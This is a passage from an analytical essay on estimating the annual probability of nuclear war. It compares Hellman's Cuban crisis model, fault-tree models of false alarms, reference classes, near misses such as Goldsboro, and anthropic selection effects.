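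If each major crisis carries a 10% chance of war and one occurs every 66 years, the risk from major crises is about 0.15% a year. A total risk of 1% a year would require either far more dangerous crises or a large contribution from smaller ones and from false alarms. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis, only 0.13% of the time since 1955, probably accounts for more than 10% of all the risk in that period. That would make the month at least 75 times as dangerous as the average one. This ratio rests on his reading of what happened in 1962, because the record of years without war can't show how much more dangerous one month was than another.

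### A model of false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler studied inadvertent nuclear war, which Hellman's Cuban model leaves out. In such a war, one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

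The model is based on the American warning system, which works in stages. When one type of sensor indicates an attack, operators hold a missile display conference to check it. If another type of sensor seems to confirm the warning, they call a threat assessment conference. If they are highly confident in the warning, a missile attack conference follows, where the president decides whether to launch. Each year from 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences.

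In the model, the probability of a crisis between the United States and Russia is at most 6% a year, with 2% the most likely value, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, a warning from even a single sensor could reach the president if nobody explained it in time. A computer drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges for these and other inputs to produce a range of estimates of the annual risk.

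| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm could cause a launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A false alarm could cause a launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of each range is either 350 or 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm that looked real is one of the inputs that most affect the model's results. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered doing so. In 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, but President Boris Yeltsin did not launch. For probabilities of this kind, the model uses Laplace's prior, which gives an average chance of 1 in 3 after one case with no launch.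 That figure mostly reflects a lack of data.

With the same method, a lower rate of false alarms reduces the model's estimate of the risk by less than it otherwise would, because fewer alarms mean fewer examples of officers correctly dismissing one. The model also assumes that Russia's system works much like the American one, and that false alarms are as frequent as in 1977–83. The United States stopped releasing false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

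Barrett and colleagues tested their results against history with the same kind of upper bound as above. The 37 years without an inadvertent war from 1975 to 2012 give a limit of about 8% a year. Their average estimates are well below that limit, but this is weak support for their model because almost any model would pass the same test.

The war in Ukraine allows a harder test. The crisis-only version of the model gives a median risk of 0.3% a year. Dividing that by a typical crisis rate of about 2.5% a year implies, very roughly, a 12% chance of inadvertent war in each crisis of about three weeks. By December 2026, the full-scale war had lasted more than eighty three-week periods. If all of them had been that dangerous, the chance of getting through them without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Either the model greatly exaggerates the danger of a crisis, or most of the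 war has not been the kind of crisis it describes, or both. The calm state of nuclear alerts since 2022 is direct evidence that the war has been less tense in this respect than October 1962.

### Fourteen routes to war

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route. Their model has two main branches:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun × chance that such a belief leads to a launch)

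The deliberate branch has six scenarios. A nuclear-armed state may be fighting a war, supporting one side in someone else's war, or facing a crisis without fighting, and each situation can escalate intentionally or unintentionally. The mistaken branch has eight scenarios, of which four begin with a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and four begin with false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events, human error or faulty equipment.

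Baum and colleagues set out fourteen scenarios and sixty historical incidents but declined to calculate a probability. They wrote that doing so would take considerable guesswork and would probably give a badly mistaken answer. Their model is therefore less quotable than Hellman's but more useful as a checklist. For example, it shows that a hotline might help with a misunderstood exercise but not with a leader who has decided to attack.

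The model also shows why high tension is so dangerous. In a crisis, threats and some kinds of false alarm become more frequent, and leaders become more likely to act on them, so all four quantities in the equation can rise together. If each doubled, the total risk would be four times as high. This is a reason to expect risk to be concentrated in short periods such as October 1962.

### What the National Academies concluded

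The US Congress ordered a study of such methods in its defence act for 2020. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Analysts often have only expert opinion to go on, and it has its own biases. The committee called the policy relevance of an overall figure "unclear". It also noted that few people had tested the order-of-magnitude approach Hellman used in 2021, and that this approach has the same weaknesses as asking experts.

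The committee saw more value in narrower questions, such as whether nuclear forces' communications work as intended, or how much a particular change would reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues, for example, estimated how much the risk would fall if the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. In their model, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Even if both figures are ten times too high, the change might still cut the risk by about two-thirds, because many of the same errors affect both.

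Errors are less likely to cancel out in a comparison between 1962 and 2026 than in the submarine calculation, which changes only one input. Nearly all the inputs changed between those years, including the warning systems, the leaders, the missiles and the causes of the dispute, so an error in the estimate for one year may not appear in the other.

In *Reflections*, Scouras compares four approaches to estimating the likelihood of nuclear use: historical case studies, expert judgement, risk models and the theory of complex systems. He concludes that none is sufficient on its own and that analysts have to combine what each offers. This is reasonable advice, as long as they don't count the same evidence more than once. Hellman's model takes its most important numbers from participants in one historical crisis, so its agreement with a case study of that crisis would prove little.

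### Choosing a reference class

Counting years treats 1962 and 1995 as equally good tests of deterrence. An analyst could instead count the crises between nuclear-armed states, about twenty so far, or the armed conflicts between them. The table includes three such conflicts: the Sino-Soviet fighting of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. No case in the table led to nuclear war.

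| Reference class | Cases | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate | Jeffreys' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1945 | 81 | 3.7% per year | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Crises between nuclear-armed states | 20 | 14% per crisis | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Armed conflicts between nuclear-armed states | 3 | 63% per conflict | 20% | 13% |
| The Cuban crisis alone | 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |

Counting crises instead of years makes little difference to the long-run average. Twenty crises in 81 years is about one every four years, and multiplying that rate by Laplace's 4.5% per crisis gives 1.1% a year, almost the same as counting years. The choice matters much more when estimating the risk at a particular moment. A person could correctly calculate a starting estimate of about 1% by treating 2026 as an ordinary year, or 4.5% by treating it as a crisis.

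The war in Ukraine is hard to classify. By Baum and colleagues' definitions, the full-scale war is a direct war for Russia, because a nuclear-armed state is one of the main combatants, and a proxy war for the United States, which supports Ukraine without fighting. Baum and colleagues consider proxy wars relatively unlikely to escalate, because they don't directly threaten the security of the nuclear states involved. That reasoning fits Korea or Vietnam better than a war in which Ukrainian drones hit Russian bomber bases. A category for wars between a nuclear power and a non-nuclear neighbour armed by another nuclear power would contain very few cases, and perhaps none as large as this one.

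Some reference classes change which event is counted as well as which cases are included. Ward Wilson, writing for Arms Control Wonk (2013), asked whether nuclear deterrence might fail 30% or 40% of the time, and said he had found obvious failures in the historical record. He was counting crises that nuclear weapons ought to have prevented. Deterrence failed by that standard in 1962, when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba despite the much larger American arsenal, but it succeeded in that no one used a nuclear weapon. The failures Wilson counted are good evidence of how often leaders take dangerous risks, but to get the rate of nuclear war from them, we would also need to estimate how often such risks end in one.

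### Whether near misses show fragility or working safeguards

Baum and colleagues' sixty incidents include one nuclear war, the Second World War, and 59 episodes that did not lead to one. Those 59 near misses do not by themselves show that the risk is high, because their number roughly cancels out of the estimate, as Hellman's number of initiating events does. A longer list of near misses raises the rate of incidents but lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war. Fifty-nine incidents in 72 years is 0.82 a year, and Laplace's rule gives each a 1 / 61 chance of leading to war, so the estimated risk is about 1.3% a year. If a stricter historian accepted only twenty of them, the rate would be 0.28 a year and the chance 1 / 22, and the estimated risk would still be about 1.3% a year.

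Near misses therefore add information only when someone judges how close each came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues did not make these judgments because experts disagree about them. They cite one group of researchers who argue that many incidents came quite close, and another author who argues that none has since 1945. Their list includes the Okinawa launch order and Able Archer, for which the evidence of a close call is poor. They think the list covers incidents involving the United States better than others because the United States is relatively open about its mistakes.

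In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified report according to which a single "low voltage switch" on one of the bombs prevented a major catastrophe. That bomb's other safety devices had failed to stop the arming sequence. The incident can be read as a near-disaster, because only one device was left, or as redundancy working as intended, because engineers fit several devices expecting some to fail.

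Both draw reasonable conclusions, but about different parts of the bomb. Suppose engineers had believed that each of three devices had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others. They would have put the chance of all three failing at one in a million. After an accident in which two of the three failed, they should suspect that crashes damage several devices at once and raise their estimate a great deal. The last switch holding is also evidence, but it favours a switch that holds 99% of the time over one that holds 50% of the time by only about two to one.

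Repeated successes by the same safeguard would be much more convincing. If the same kind of switch had held in ten independent accidents, the evidence would favour 99% reliability over 50% by more than 900 to 1. But different safeguards ended the famous incidents. At Goldsboro it was a switch. In 1960, when an early-warning system reported Soviet missiles with "99.9% certainty", officers eventually worked out that it had detected the rising moon. On the submarine B-59 it was probably a calm officer. Ten successes by ten different safeguards do not show that any one of them is reliable, though they suggest that having many safeguards is safer than having one.

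How much a near miss should raise someone's estimate of the risk also depends on what they expected. Goldsboro should alarm a person who thought the nuclear forces never made serious mistakes. Someone who already assumed that large military organisations have accidents every few years, and catch most of them in time, has less reason to change their mind.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

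All these calculations may be flawed because people can only count the years without nuclear war if enough of them are still alive. This is an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that such effects lead scientists to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. Their examples were natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

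In a simplified version of the argument, there are 100 planets like Earth. A catastrophe strikes 50 of them and destroys all intelligent life on 45 of those. Observers remain on the 50 planets that escaped and on 5 that did not. Only 5 of these 55 planets, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their record, although the true frequency was 50%.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) denies that this produces the kind of bias found in a study of successful companies that leaves out the bankrupt ones. The strongest reason to doubt such a bias is that survival is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe a hit, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, a planet is more likely to survive if catastrophes are rare, and its observers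 should take that into account when they interpret their historical record.

The disagreement is about whether observers may count their own existence as evidence. If they take it as given before calculating, a long past without an extinction-level war has a probability of 100% whatever the rate of such wars, so they can't learn from it how likely such a war was. Otherwise the ordinary formulas apply, including the upper bound of 3.7%. Leslie's prisoner example is a good argument for the ordinary formulas, but philosophers have not settled the question.

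For a war that most people would survive, it hardly matters who is right. One way to give the selection effect its full weight is to count each possible history in proportion to the people left to look back on it. Let p be the chance of 81 years without nuclear war, and s the share of people who would remain after one. The chance that a person looking back sees no war is then:

p / (p + s(1 − p))

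The table shows the result for a risk of 1% a year, together with the new 95% upper bound.

| Share of people left after a war | Chance of looking back on 81 years without one, at 1% a year | Upper bound on the annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection effect) | 44% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 47% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 89% | 6.5% |
| None | 100% | No limit |

If nine-tenths of humanity would survive, the correction is tiny compared with the difference between Laplace's prior and Jeffreys'. It becomes important only if a war would kill nearly everyone. Most people in 1962 lived outside the countries the two sides planned to attack, and historians in Brazil or India could probably have written about the war. The number of deaths from hunger is much less certain. Barrett and colleagues note that a war fought with much of the American and Russian arsenals could severely reduce food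 production for years, which might move the share of survivors towards the values in the table's lower rows.

The selection effect would then make the whole period since 1945 less reassuring. It would do little to settle whether October 1962 or the war in Ukraine carried more risk, because everyone who can ask the question lives in a world where neither led to nuclear war.
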